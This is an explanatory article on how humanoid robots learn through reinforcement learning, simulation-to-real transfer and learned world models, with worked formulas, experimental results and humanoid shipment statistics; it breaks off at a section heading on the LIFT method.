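# Humanoid robots that learn from real-world interaction: reinforcement learning, world models and safety

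## What does it mean for a humanoid robot to learn from interaction?

A humanoid robot is a machine shaped roughly like a person, with a head, arms and usually two legs. For decades, engineers worked out each motion and wrote it into software. Many humanoids now run at least partly on neural networks trained on recorded examples and through trial and error. A robot learns from interaction when the consequences of its own actions feed back into its training. The controller produces a movement, sensors record what happened, and an algorithm adjusts the controller. The interaction may take place on a physical robot, in a physics simulator, or inside a learned model that predicts the effects of actions. Safety is difficult because a heavy robot may stand near people and make movements that nobody programmed beforehand.

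### Programmed robots and learned policies

Most working robots still follow a program. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts the number of industrial robots in use at around 5 million, most of which repeat a single job, such as spray-painting cars. An engineer specifies the path and speed, and the arm repeats them. *A Survey* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) places these machines at the lowest of five levels of robot intelligence, because they run fixed scripts or an operator's live commands with almost no perception of their surroundings. Robots one level up follow simple rules. For example, a cleaning robot turns when a sensor detects an obstacle. An engineer can still trace a given movement of such a robot to a line of code.

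A learned policy is a function, usually a neural network, that turns what a robot senses into its next action. Its output depends on millions or billions of numerical weights set by a training algorithm. Engineers chose the goal, the data and the network, but not the motion. If the robot finds a cup lying on its side in a kitchen that wasn't in the training data, the network will still output some movement, good or bad. Learned behaviour lies outside pre-programmed limits in the sense that there is no list of possible motions for anyone to check. The motors still have a maximum torque, and conventional software underneath the policy can block or alter a command.

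### Reward and expected return

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy by trial and error so that it collects as much reward as possible over time. Take a robot reaching for a cup. The state is the situation at one instant: the angles and speeds of the joints, the position of the cup, whether the fingers touch it. (Sensors capture only part of this, and the policy has to work from that part.) The action is the next command, perhaps a target angle for every joint. The reward is a number that tells the learning algorithm how well the robot is doing, say 10 points at the moment the fingers close around the cup and zero at every other step. Training searches for the policy π with the highest expected return:

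J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over rollouts (runs of the policy), which vary in such things as where the cup stands and how noisy the sensors are.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that γ is 0.99 and the policy acts 50 times a second. A fast reach takes 20 steps and succeeds 90% of the time, but knocks the cup over the other 10%. A careful reach takes 40 steps and always succeeds. Discounting reduces the 10 points for success to 8.18 after 20 steps and 6.69 after 40. The fast reach therefore has an expected return of 0.9 × 8.18, or 7.36, which is higher than the careful reach's 6.69. If the engineer adds a 10-point penalty for knocking the cup over, the fast reach's expected return falls to 6.54. Training then favours the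 careful reach, although only the scoring has changed.

The robot must sometimes try the careful reach for the algorithm to learn that it scores better. Trying actions other than the one that currently looks best is called exploration. On a physical robot, exploration means making movements whose outcome is unknown, which is one reason most humanoid training takes place in simulation.

### Demonstrations, world models and VLAs

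Imitation learning, also called behaviour cloning, uses no reward. A person steers the robot by remote control while a computer records pairs of sensor readings and commands, and the training algorithm adjusts the network until it reproduces the commands. *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models* (Karcini, Mehrban and colleagues, 2026) gives the scale of such collections: the DROID dataset holds about 76,000 demonstrations, or 350 hours, and the RT-1 policy learned from about 130,000 episodes on thirteen robots. These were robot arms, some on wheeled bases, and none walked. The data are expensive because each recorded movement is specific to one robot's body and any failure may break something. The robot also learns to move at the speed of the person controlling it. In *KinetIQ*, the robot maker Humanoid describes its control software and reports that when engineers ran a copied skill for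 feeding parts into a machine at 2.6 times its recorded speed, the success rate fell. The gripper on the company's wheeled robot was already closing as fast as it could, so a sped-up arm can start to pull away before the fingers have a grip.

A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen next, given the current situation and an action. For the cup, the input might be a camera image and the command "hand two centimetres forward", and the output an image in which the hand is nearer or the cup has tipped. A robot can feed each prediction back in as the next situation to produce an imagined rollout, which it can use to compare plans or to practise. Long and colleagues distinguish a world model, which is an internal representation that a network has extracted from data, from a physics simulator, whose equations of motion people write explicitly. Some recent systems merge the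 world model with the policy and output both future video frames and the next movements.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large neural network that takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs robot motions. Developers usually start with a model that has already learned from images and text on the internet, then train it on robot demonstrations. OpenVLA, an open-source VLA with 7 billion parameters, was trained on about 970,000 demonstrations. Karcini and colleagues also describe VLAs for humanoids. In NVIDIA's GR00T N1, one module interprets the scene and the instruction, and another generates the motor commands. Helix, from the company Figure, controls the upper body, including the fingers. The term VLA refers to a network's inputs and outputs, not to how it learned. Most VLAs learned chiefly by imitation, and RL can improve them afterwards. Humanoid's engineers wrote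 that VLAs could not yet perform arbitrary new tasks without further training, so they collect demonstrations for each skill and then refine it.

### The layers of control

One network rarely does everything. Humanoid's system is a fairly typical stack, and the company gives the speed of each layer.

| Layer | What it does | How often it acts | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet planning | Divides work among several robots | Seconds to minutes, or longer | AI agent that uses robots as tools |
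| Task planning | Breaks a job into steps and reacts to failures | Seconds to minutes | AI model that calls the robot's skills as tools |
| Manipulation | Turns images and one instruction into target positions for hands, torso and pelvis | 10 times a second | VLA |
| Whole-body balance | Turns those targets into joint commands and keeps the robot upright | 50 times a second | Conventional calculation for the upper body, RL policy for the legs |
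| Joint control | Absorbs impacts and fast disturbances | 1,000 times a second | Low-level motor control |

The balance layer acts five times, and the joint controllers a hundred times, for each output of the manipulation layer, so the VLA is far too slow to catch a stumble. The VLA also works from slightly old information, because it predicts one to two seconds of movement at a time and computes the next stretch while the robot is carrying out the previous one.

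Humanoid controls its robot's balance separately from its arms, which makes the robot more predictable but less able to catch itself when it falls. The upper body uses inverse kinematics, a standard calculation of the joint angles that put a hand in a given place. This lets engineers impose hard constraints. When the robot carries a storage box, for example, the software can lock the two hands in a fixed position relative to each other so that the arms don't squeeze too hard. The legs run on a policy that the company trained purely in simulation. It treats the movement of the arms as an outside disturbance, so the robot cannot throw out an arm to save itself from falling, as a person would. Other groups train a single policy for the whole body, which recovers that ability but makes the robot somewhat less predictable.

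### Four meanings of "learning"

In the simplest sense, learning from interaction means training before release. Developers train the policy, test it, freeze its weights and install it on the robot. The robot may have gone through years of simulated experience, but it gains no skill from the work it does after installation.

A robot can also adapt without any change to its network's weights. If the network receives the last second or so of sensor readings as well as the current ones, its output can change in response to a slippery floor or a heavy load, because these affect the readings. The adjustment is lost when the memory is cleared, and training has already fixed how the network responds to each history of readings, although from the outside the robot appears to be learning as it works.

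Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on new data, here from the robot's own attempts. The company Humanoid records its robots' autonomous runs alongside human demonstrations and can train on the successful ones. Its engineers also use DAgger, a method in which a person supplies the right action for situations the policy's own actions led to. This matters because perfect demonstrations contain no examples of how to recover from the policy's mistakes. Fine-tuning produces a new set of weights, which developers can test before any robot runs them.

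When a deployed fleet is continually updated, learning becomes an ongoing process in which robots work, send back data and repeatedly receive new weights. Engineers at Humanoid describe a system in which the algorithm counts each intervention by a human operator as a negative reward, so the policy improves as the fleet operates. They present this as an opportunity that RL offers, and how much robots gain from practice on real tasks is a separate question. Continual updating matters to anyone who has to certify a robot, because each update replaces the network that was tested, while a robot with frozen weights keeps running it.

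### Why humanoids are harder than arms or four-legged robots

An industrial arm typically has six or seven joints, a four-legged robot usually has twelve, and a humanoid commonly has between 20 and 40, depending on its hands. If a learner tried only three settings for each joint, an arm with seven joints would have 2,187 possible combinations, a four-legged robot about 531,000, and a humanoid with 29 joints about 69 trillion. Learning algorithms do not try every combination, but the space they have to explore still grows exponentially with the number of joints.

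The joints also depend on each other, since a humanoid that stretches out an arm shifts its weight. A robot standing still stays up only while its centre of mass lies above its support area, the ground enclosed by its points of contact. A four-legged robot in a slow walk can lift one foot and still have a wide triangle of support, while a humanoid in mid-step has only the sole of one foot. The humanoid must also correct a lean quickly, because the lean of an upright body grows exponentially, with a time constant of √(h/g), where h is the height of the centre of mass and g is the acceleration of gravity. For a height of 0.9 metres, the time constant is 0.3 seconds, so an uncorrected lean, once under way, doubles about every fifth of a second.

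Humanoids can also fall. A 70-kilogram humanoid whose centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres releases about 550 joules into its own joints or a person standing in the way. During training, each fall may require a repair and a pause while someone sets the robot upright. The usual emergency measure of cutting the power and applying the brakes works for a robot arm, but a standing humanoid falls when it loses power.

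### How many humanoids exist, and what they do

Humanoids are still rare compared with other robots. Factories installed around 542,000 industrial robots in 2024 (Kitson, *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025*, 2026), while Rachman and colleagues give an estimate of about 2,500 humanoids shipped that year. The market research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier (Counterpoint Research, *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026*, 2026). The firm counted over 16,000 more in the third quarter, bringing the total for the first three quarters to more than 38,000 (Eastmoney, *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台*, 2026).

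Rachman and colleagues cite a projection from the Japanese firm Yano of around 82,000 humanoids shipped in 2026. That now looks too high, based on Counterpoint's count. To reach it, makers would have to ship some 44,000 humanoids in the last quarter, more than in the previous nine months combined, whereas Counterpoint's own forecast of just over 50,000 requires about 12,000. The projection is also hard to reconcile with a newer Yano forecast. Yano Research Institute's *フィジカルAI世界市場に関する調査を実施（2026年）* (2026) puts the year's shipments of AI-driven robots at about 100,000 across seven categories, including humanoids, drones and industrial arms. Other forecasts range from Berg Insight's 16,000, as summarised by I-Connect007, to Bank of America's 90,000. Counterpoint's half-year count had already passed 16,000.

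Counts of past years disagree too. For 2025 they include:

- about 7,000 sold, from the International Federation of Robotics, in Kitson's article;
- roughly 13,000 shipped, from the research firm Omdia, as Ngo (2026), in *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*, reports;
- 16,000 installed, in Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*;
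- more than 18,000 shipped, from the market research firm IDC (2026);
- more than 20,000 produced, in Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025, but commercial deployments remain limited* (2026).

The figures differ partly because organisations count different machines. A Morgan Stanley forecast for China, reported in a Shanghai Stock Exchange news item (2026), excludes prototypes, pre-order trials and machines for internal use. The federation's low figure covers only industrial and professional service robots and omits consumer, military and medical ones, according to Yicai's *2025年全球售出约7000台人形机器人* (2026). The word "humanoid" is also used loosely. The Fujitsu economist 金 (2026) notes in *加速する中国のヒューマノイドロボット戦略* that in practice it includes robots with wheels instead of legs, and Counterpoint's account of the leading vendors mentions a wheeled two-armed model.

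Analysts also disagree about individual companies' shipments, so definitions don't fully explain the differences between their totals. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives 19,100 shipments for the first half of 2026, including 8,400 from the Chinese maker AgiBot and 5,900 from its rival Unitree. Counterpoint counts 9,700 for AgiBot and more than 7,000 for Unitree, and these differences account for most of the gap between the two totals. A Chinese industry alliance claims over 30,000 for Chinese vendors alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). Shipments are undoubtedly growing rapidly, but any single total could easily be off by a third.

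Most of these robots do not yet do ordinary work. IDC found that more than 85% of deployments in 2025 were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours, and Interact Analysis put real-world applications at around 10% of the units produced. Counterpoint found that entertainment and research (including the production of training data) still accounted for over 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026, compared with 13% for manufacturing and 5% for warehouses and logistics. TechNode puts the share for "industrial and commercial" uses at more than 70%, but that category is probably broad enough to include robots rented out to dance. Interact Analysis expects near-term deployments to stay mostly semi-autonomous, with human operators or fixed rules handling some tasks.

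Robots that serve people in parks, shops and other public places supplied most of the growth in the third quarter of 2026, Eastmoney reports. This shift matters for safety because the people nearby have no training in how to behave around a robot. These robots therefore need to be very reliable. Rachman and colleagues note that a robot that acts as intended in 99% of its 10,000 daily movements still makes 100 mistakes a day.

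## Why is most humanoid training done in simulation, and what happens on the real robot?

A humanoid that learns to walk by trial and error falls hundreds of times before it succeeds. In a simulator those falls do no damage, and thousands of robots can practise at once. Developers therefore train the policy almost entirely in simulation and then copy the finished network onto the real robot. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) describes offline training followed by frozen weights as the usual pattern across the field.

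### The standard recipe

In March 2025, for example, the company Figure presented a walking controller trained in simulation. *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* describes how one network controls thousands of simulated Figure 02 robots in parallel, gathering years of experience in a few hours. Even if simulated time ran no faster than real time, 4,000 robots would log five and a half months of walking every hour. Each simulated robot has slightly different physical properties and meets its own mix of terrain, trips, slips and shoves.

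The reward is a sum of several terms. In Figure's controller, one term rises as the robot's motion comes closer to recorded human walking, because training can otherwise settle on a gait that works but looks unnatural. Other terms cover the commanded speed, power consumption, and robustness to pushes and uneven ground. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaBrain-WBC-0.5*, give the formula for such terms in a controller that makes the Unitree G1 humanoid follow whole-body motions:

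r = exp(−‖e‖² / σ²)

Here e is the error and σ sets how strict the term is. For the head and wrists, σ is 10 centimetres, so an error of 5 centimetres gives 78% of the maximum reward for that term, 10 centimetres gives 37%, and 20 centimetres gives about 2%. The total reward also includes penalties for jerky commands, joints near their limits and unwanted contacts.

Getting the reward terms to work together takes effort. In *ASAP* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a policy being trained to make a G1 jump first learned to stay on the ground, which avoided the penalties for bad landings. The researchers solved this by initially ending an attempt only when the robot strayed 1.5 metres from the reference motion, then tightening the limit to 0.3 metres during training. Many groups use more than 20 reward terms, but *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues,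 2025) found that fewer than 10 were enough for robust walking. A shorter list is also easier to tune.

### Proximal policy optimisation

Most groups improve the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in 2017. The current policy controls the simulated robots for a short stretch, with some randomness in its actions. A second network, the critic, estimates the expected return from each situation. An action's advantage, A, is the difference between the return that followed it and the critic's estimate. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

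PPO goes over the same batch of experience several times, which gets more out of the data but can push the weights too far. The batch came from the old policy and is a poor guide to one that behaves very differently. A walking policy that a single oversized update has ruined will also gather its next batch mostly by falling over. PPO discourages such updates with a clipped objective. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The algorithm maximises

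L = E[ min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) ]

where "clip" holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is typically 0.2.

Suppose the old policy took a longer step with probability 0.10, and the step turned out well, with an advantage of +2. Raising the probability to 0.12 lifts this action's contribution from 2 to 2.4. Raising it to 0.20 would give 4 without clipping, but clipping keeps the contribution at 2.4, so going above 0.12 brings no further gain. Now suppose the step turned out badly, with an advantage of −2, and an update to the shared weights raised its probability to 0.20 anyway. The formula takes the lower of the clipped term, −2.4, and the unclipped term, −4, so the full penalty applies and strongly pushes the next pass over the batch to lower the probability.

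Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with ε set to 0.2. With no limit on the updates, it was −0.39, because training on one task produced a policy far worse than random.

PPO discards each batch of experience after using it, which is practical when a simulator can generate more. It has become the standard choice partly because it is easy to run on thousands of simulated robots in parallel. Seo and colleagues instead used off-policy algorithms, which store and reuse old experience. With one consumer graphics card, their method trained the G1 and another humanoid, the Booster T1, to walk on rough ground under random pushes in 15 minutes, much faster than PPO. Speed matters because the first policy is seldom good enough. Developers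 test it on the robot, find where the simulator doesn't match reality, correct it and train again.

A simulator also supplies information that a real robot lacks. In Cheng and colleagues' system, the critic receives 1,756 numbers, including the exact pose of every body part, while the policy uses only readings that the robot's own sensors can provide. The developers can leave the critic off the robot because only training requires it.

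### Domain randomisation and transfer

Nobody knows the exact friction of a floor or strength of a worn motor. Domain randomisation therefore varies the simulator's settings during training, which maximises the average return across them. If the ranges are wide enough, the real robot's conditions fall within them. Cheng and colleagues draw static friction from a range of 0.3 to 1.6, multiply the mass of the torso and wrists by a factor of 0.8 to 2.5, and shift the torso's centre of mass by up to 5 centimetres. Every four to six seconds, they also abruptly change the robot's speed by up to half a metre per second in each horizontal direction, which acts like a shove.

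A policy trained on wide ranges, so that it can cope with both ice and rubber, may walk cautiously on every surface. Gao and colleagues give this as a reason why randomisation alone is a poor way to achieve agile movement. Policies that adapt to recent sensor readings, as described earlier, need less of this caution. Randomisation also cannot make up for an effect that the simulator leaves out.

The last step is to run the policy on the robot without further training, which researchers call zero-shot transfer. Figure adds a conventional control loop that corrects the motors' torque about a thousand times a second, to compensate for errors in how the simulation models the motors. The company showed ten robots walking with the same network and no individual adjustment. This is good evidence that the policy tolerates differences between robots of the same design, but Figure did not publish a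 fall rate with the demonstration.

### From blind walking to whole-body control

Radosavovic, Xiao and colleagues tested this approach more thoroughly in an earlier paper, *Real-World Humanoid Locomotion with Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They used thousands of randomised simulations to train a controller for Digit, a humanoid 1.6 metres tall that weighs 45 kilograms. The controller received the last 16 steps of sensor readings and actions, which covered about a third of a second. Before using the real robot, they ran each candidate controller in a more accurate simulator from Digit's manufacturer, solely to screen out unsafe ones.

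Digit then walked outdoors for a week of full-day tests on pavements, running tracks and wet grass. It used no safety frame and did not fall. Because it had no cameras, it sometimes caught a foot on a step, but it lifted its legs higher and faster on the next attempts, although its training had included no steps. Digit moved sideways better to the left than to the right, did not follow speed commands perfectly, and could still fall if someone pulled hard on its cable.

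Since then, the same approach has been used on larger robots and to control more of the body. In *HuMBLE*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) used about three hours of recorded human movement to train a steerable gait for two versions of Boston Dynamics' Atlas and for the G1, and one Atlas walked in front of a live audience. In *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors*, a policy from Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) let a real G1 walk, run and get up from its front or back. The policy's weights were frozen, and it switched between modes without a command.

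GigaBrain-WBC-0.5 lets a person steer the robot's whole body while it climbs, sits or carries things. Motion recordings seldom include the chairs and steps people were using, so Cheng and colleagues wrote software to infer these objects. It places a surface where a foot or hip slows sharply and then stays put. From about 2,190 hours of recordings, it recovered about 73 hours of contact with terrain. People checked 200 of the reconstructions and judged 92% of them correct.

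The controller was trained in one simulator and tested in another, where it completed 81% of 150 terrain motions, against 14% to 19% for three rival controllers. Most of that lead comes from the data, because the success rate fell to 12% without the reconstructed terrain. The controller also got up from 99% of simulated falls, compared with at most 6% for the rivals. Its training differed here too, because Cheng and colleagues had started some practice runs with the robot already on the floor. They also showed the controller working on a real G1, which sat on a box, stepped onto a platform, lifted a fire extinguisher and stood up after a kick knocked it over. They gave no success rates for these demonstrations, so the 99% applies only to a simulated robot.

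All of these controllers work without camera images, so the simulator doesn't have to reproduce how the world looks. Using cameras makes transfer harder, but not impossible. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025) describes a camera-driven door-opening policy that was refined by RL in simulation, with heavy randomisation, with the aim of transferring it directly to the real robot.

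### The sim-to-real gap and how ASAP narrows it

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a simulator and the physical world, and it makes policies trained in simulation perform worse on hardware. Real sensors are noisy, motors are weaker or slower than their specifications, and some mechanisms are hard to model. Radosavovic and colleagues trained Digit in a simulator that could not represent the closed linkages in the robot's legs, so they substituted stiff virtual springs. Errors also build up, because a small difference in ankle torque changes how the foot lands, which changes the whole next step.

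Engineers can measure the robot and correct the simulator's parameters, a method called system identification. This works only for errors that one of the chosen parameters can express. ASAP learns the correction from data instead:

1. The team trains a policy in simulation to follow a human motion, then runs it on the real robot and records the commands and the resulting movement with a motion-capture system.
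2. They replay the same commands in the simulator, where the robot ends up somewhere else.
3. RL trains a "delta action" model that adds a correction to each command, with a higher reward the closer the simulated robot comes to the recorded one.
4. They freeze this model inside the simulator and continue training the original policy there.
5. The improved policy goes back onto the robot without the delta model, because the real robot already has the physics that the model was imitating.

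The corrected simulator computes the next state as f(s, a + Δ(s, a)), where f is the original simulator, s the state, a the command and Δ the learned correction. If the real motors are too weak for a jump that succeeds in simulation, Δ weakens the leg commands. The same jump then fails in simulation too, so the policy has to learn a motion that works with weaker motors.

Gao and colleagues replayed one second of recorded commands in a test that used one simulator in place of the real world. The average position error was 81 millimetres without correction, 78 with system identification and 38 with ASAP. On the real G1, the error fell by a smaller percentage, and each result came from a single motion. It fell 18% for a kick, from 61 to 50 millimetres, and 30% for a one-legged balancing pose, from 159 to 112. The balancing pose was not among the motions used to train the correction.

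The experiment also showed that collecting data on real robots can damage them. Correcting all 23 joints would have required more than 400 recorded motion clips, but the motors overheated during the jumps and kicks, and two G1 robots broke. So the team settled for 100 clips and corrected only the four ankle joints, where the G1's linkage makes the simulator especially inaccurate.

### What blocks training on the robot itself

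Learning on the hardware would avoid the gap between simulation and reality, and four-legged robots have already learned to walk within minutes of real practice. In *STRIDE*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) simulated a single robot learning at real-time speed to find out what a humanoid would need. Their method used stiffer joint control and added a mirror image of half the experience it learned from, so that a step with the left leg also trained the right. The simulated G1 and Booster T1 learned to walk after about 13 minutes of movement and 440 falls, roughly one fall every two seconds. Without these two additions, the robots fell more than 2,000 times on average, and only half of the runs succeeded within 83 minutes.

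If a person took one minute to stand a physical robot up after each fall, 440 falls would add more than seven hours of work to 13 minutes of learning, even without repairs. Laboratories often hang the robot from a fixed frame, but the frame drags on the robot while it is still unsteady, which spoils the data. Robot arms that practise handling objects don't fall over, because they are bolted to a table or mounted on a stable base.

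The reward is a less obvious obstacle, because most walking rewards depend on how fast the robot's body is moving, and a humanoid has no sensor that measures this directly. The same problem arises when researchers only want to evaluate a finished policy. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) worked out how far a real G1 had walked by feeding logged joint angles and motion-sensor readings back through a simulator.

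Bohlinger and Peters replaced the speed reward with one based on acceleration, which the robot's motion sensor does measure. But to keep the robot walking at a steady speed, the method still has to estimate speed by adding up accelerations, so errors add up too. If the sensor misjudges the robot's tilt by 0.3 degrees, gravity contributes a false acceleration of about 0.05 metres per second squared. Over a 12-second practice run, that becomes a speed error of 0.6 metres per second, more than the robot's target speed of 0.5. The simulated sensor had no such errors, and Bohlinger and Peters expect them to matter when they move to real robots.

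Finally, a single real robot gathers data slowly. At 50 actions a second, it takes 83 minutes to collect 250,000 samples, while 4,000 simulated robots produce as many in just over a second of simulated time.

### Robot-Trains-Robot

In *Robot Trains Robot*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) tackled these obstacles by using a second robot to support, measure and reset the learner. The learner was ToddlerBot, an open-source humanoid that is 0.56 metres tall, weighs 3.4 kilograms, has 30 joints and costs less than $6,000. A UR5, a common industrial arm, held it by the shoulders with four elastic ropes, and a force sensor at the end of the arm measured every pull. ToddlerBot practised walking on a treadmill.

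The arm gave way to horizontal movement, so the robot could sway and step freely, but kept its height fixed. Over 50,000 control steps it sank by 2 centimetres and gradually took away its support. The treadmill sped up or slowed down according to the pull on the ropes and the lean of the torso, which kept the robot in place and made the belt's speed a good measure of walking speed. That solved the reward problem:

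r = exp(−100 (v − v_target)²)

where v is the treadmill speed in metres per second. An error of 0.1 metres per second cuts the reward to 37% of its maximum. If the robot leaned too far or pulled too hard sideways, the arm lifted it and set it upright for the next attempt.

#### Tuning 1,024 numbers instead of a network

Hu and colleagues trained the walking policy in three stages, two of them in simulation. The first stage used 1,000 randomised worlds. An encoder network turned each world's physical settings, such as friction, damping and body mass, into a vector of 1,024 numbers that describes its dynamics. At every layer of the policy network, the system uses this vector to compute a scale γ and a shift β for each internal value h, which becomes γh + β. The same weights can therefore produce somewhat different gaits in slippery and sticky worlds.

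Nobody can measure all of these settings on the real robot, so its correct vector is unknown. The next stage froze the network and used PPO to search for a single vector that worked well across all the simulated worlds, which gave the robot a safe starting point. Training then moved to the hardware, where PPO adjusted the vector but not the policy's weights. A new critic learned from scratch because the old one relied on some information that exists only in simulation.

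Tuning a thousand numbers takes less data than tuning a whole network, which matters because every batch on a real robot takes time and wears out parts. Freezing the weights also preserves what the policy learned about balance, so changing the vector mostly shifts the policy between gaits it has already learned. When Hu and colleagues let PPO change all the weights on the real robot, walking improved at first and then quickly collapsed. A small additional network that corrected the frozen policy's output avoided the collapse but learned more slowly.

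After twenty minutes of training on the real robot, the policy walked roughly twice as fast as it had straight from simulation. The team then compared versions of the system at a fixed treadmill speed of 0.15 metres per second, with three training runs for each version.

| Version | Forward or backward lean of the torso | Vertical force on the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 3.0° | 1.0 N |
| Same policy without real-world tuning | 3.7° | 3.7 N |
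| Additional correction network instead of the vector | 5.5° | 2.3 N |
| Arm rigid in the horizontal directions | 8.9° | 2.3 N |
| Arm high throughout training | 7.2° | 2.4 N |
| Arm low throughout training | 6.4° | 3.2 N |

The difference in lean between the tuned and untuned policies is smaller than the variation between runs. The arm's supporting force is better evidence that tuning helped. It fell from about 11% of the robot's weight to 3%, so the tuned robot was supporting almost all of its own weight. Lowering the arm gradually also mattered. When the arm was always high, the reward rose quickly in training but collapsed once the arm came down, because the policy had learned to lean on it. When the arm was always low, the robot fell so often early on that its data were poor.

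Hu and colleagues also tested Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), a method first developed for four-legged robots that estimates the vector continuously from recent movement. In simulation, their policy achieved a return of 316 with the correct vector, 305 with the single shared one and only 10 with RMA's estimate. Because the design benefits more from a good vector but is very sensitive to a bad one, the search in simulation had to come before the work on the real robot. On hardware, the robot walked with the team's complete version of RMA, but it leaned forward by about 12 degrees and the arm often had to keep it from falling.

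#### Learning to swing from scratch

The other task involved no training in simulation, because elastic ropes are hard to simulate. ToddlerBot hung from the arm and had to pump its legs to swing as high as possible. Software found the main rhythm in the force sensor's last 1,000 readings and based the reward on the strength of the pull at that rhythm. The robot learned a regular swing within 15 minutes of practice.

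A rough policy first collected 50,000 steps of mediocre swinging. The critic learned from this data, and then a new policy started from scratch with the trained critic. The version without this preparation improved most slowly. For part of the time, the arm moved by up to 5 centimetres, either with the swing to help it or against it to disturb it. Both worked better than keeping the arm still, and helping worked best, probably because it gave the critic data on high swings before the policy could produce them.

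The task was much easier than learning to walk from scratch because the robot was hanging and could not fall, its left and right legs had to move together, and it used only its hips, knees and ankles. The result shows that a humanoid can learn something useful from real experience alone when the equipment removes the danger, but not whether it could learn to balance that way.

### Would this work with a full-size humanoid?

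Hu and colleagues argue that their setup would work for a larger robot with stronger equipment. Their UR5 can lift only 5 kilograms, but some industrial arms can lift 600, and an overhead crane with a force sensor could follow a robot around a large hall without a treadmill. The method for tuning the vector does not depend on the robot's size. A taller robot also topples more slowly, which would give the supporting machine more time to react. By the formula in the previous section, the time constant is 0.3 seconds for a centre of mass at 0.9 metres and about 0.17 seconds for one at 0.28 metres, which is half of ToddlerBot's height.

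A late reaction has far worse consequences with a full-size humanoid, though. If ToddlerBot's centre of mass drops by 25 centimetres, the fall releases about 8 joules, compared with about 550 for the 70-kilogram humanoid in the earlier example. The team chose a light robot so that it could train unattended without damaging itself or its surroundings. An arm or crane strong enough to catch a full-size humanoid is also a hazard, and would need barriers and its own safety system.

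Endurance may be just as hard to achieve. ToddlerBot's motors can run for more than an hour without overheating, while the G1s in the ASAP experiment failed during demanding motions. Walking is gentler than jumping, but early training is full of stumbles and sudden corrections. People also designed the arm's schedule and the rewards by hand for each task, so every new skill would need its own engineering.

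Moderate fine-tuning of a full-size humanoid that can already walk therefore looks feasible with existing industrial equipment, although Hu and colleagues have shown it only on a 3.4-kilogram robot that stayed attached to the arm during testing. Learning to walk from scratch at full size is much further off, because the robot would still fall hundreds of times. One way to protect the hardware is to do the risky exploration in a learned model of the robot's dynamics, as the LIFT method does.

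## How can a robot practise inside a learned model of its own dynamics?

In model-based RL, the robot first runs its current policy for a short time while a computer records each state, each command and the state that followed. A training algorithm uses these records to fit a world model of the robot's movements. The policy then attempts the task repeatedly inside the model, and RL improves it according to the predicted results. The robot runs the improved policy, some of the new records show where the model was wrong, and the cycle repeats.

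During the imagined practice, the algorithm maximises the model-predicted return:

J_φ(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ], with each sₜ₊₁ drawn from P_φ( · | sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is the policy's action, and P_φ is the world model with weights φ. The formula is the ordinary expected return, except that the next state comes from the world model instead of the real robot. A policy with a high J_φ therefore does well on the robot only to the extent that the model's predictions are accurate.

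Imagined steps require only computing time. *SuperMimic* (2026) describes a world model for whole-body humanoid control that runs more than ten times as fast as a physics simulator. The model is also differentiable because it is a neural network, so the algorithm can calculate directly how a small change in a command would alter the predicted outcome. PPO has to infer this from many trials. Using these calculations, SuperMimic matched PPO's best result in the same world model with about one sixty-fourth as many imagined steps.

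### From an hour of practice to three minutes

Dreamer, a well-known algorithm of this kind, compresses sensor readings into a compact code and predicts the next code, which takes much less computation than predicting every pixel of the next camera image. Its imagined rollouts last 16 steps, and a critic estimates the rewards that would come after them.

In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) ran Dreamer on physical robots without a simulator. One of them, the four-legged Unitree A1, started on its back. It rolled over within five minutes, stood up about twenty minutes later and walked after about an hour. A standard algorithm without a world model learned only to roll over in that time. The researchers then repeatedly knocked the A1 down with a pole, and within ten more minutes it learned to withstand light pushes and to get up quickly after hard ones.

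The A1 fell many times while learning, and its policy still took random actions on the hardware. Wu and colleagues filtered out rapid changes in the motor commands to protect the motors, and intervened when the robot reached the edge of its practice area.

Two years later, *Learning to Walk from Three Minutes of Real-World Data* (Levy, Westenbroek and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) introduced SSRL, a method that taught a four-legged Unitree Go1 to walk using only 18,000 time steps of data, or three minutes. The Go1 reached 0.98 metres per second on hard ground and 0.53 on memory foam. SSRL's main advance was to build the known laws of motion into the world model, so that the network had less to learn. The Go1's training time is not directly comparable with the A1's, because the Go1 started on its feet and its policy only adjusted a built-in pattern of stepping on the spot, while the A1 had to discover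 both standing and stepping.

### LIFT: a physics equation with a learned part

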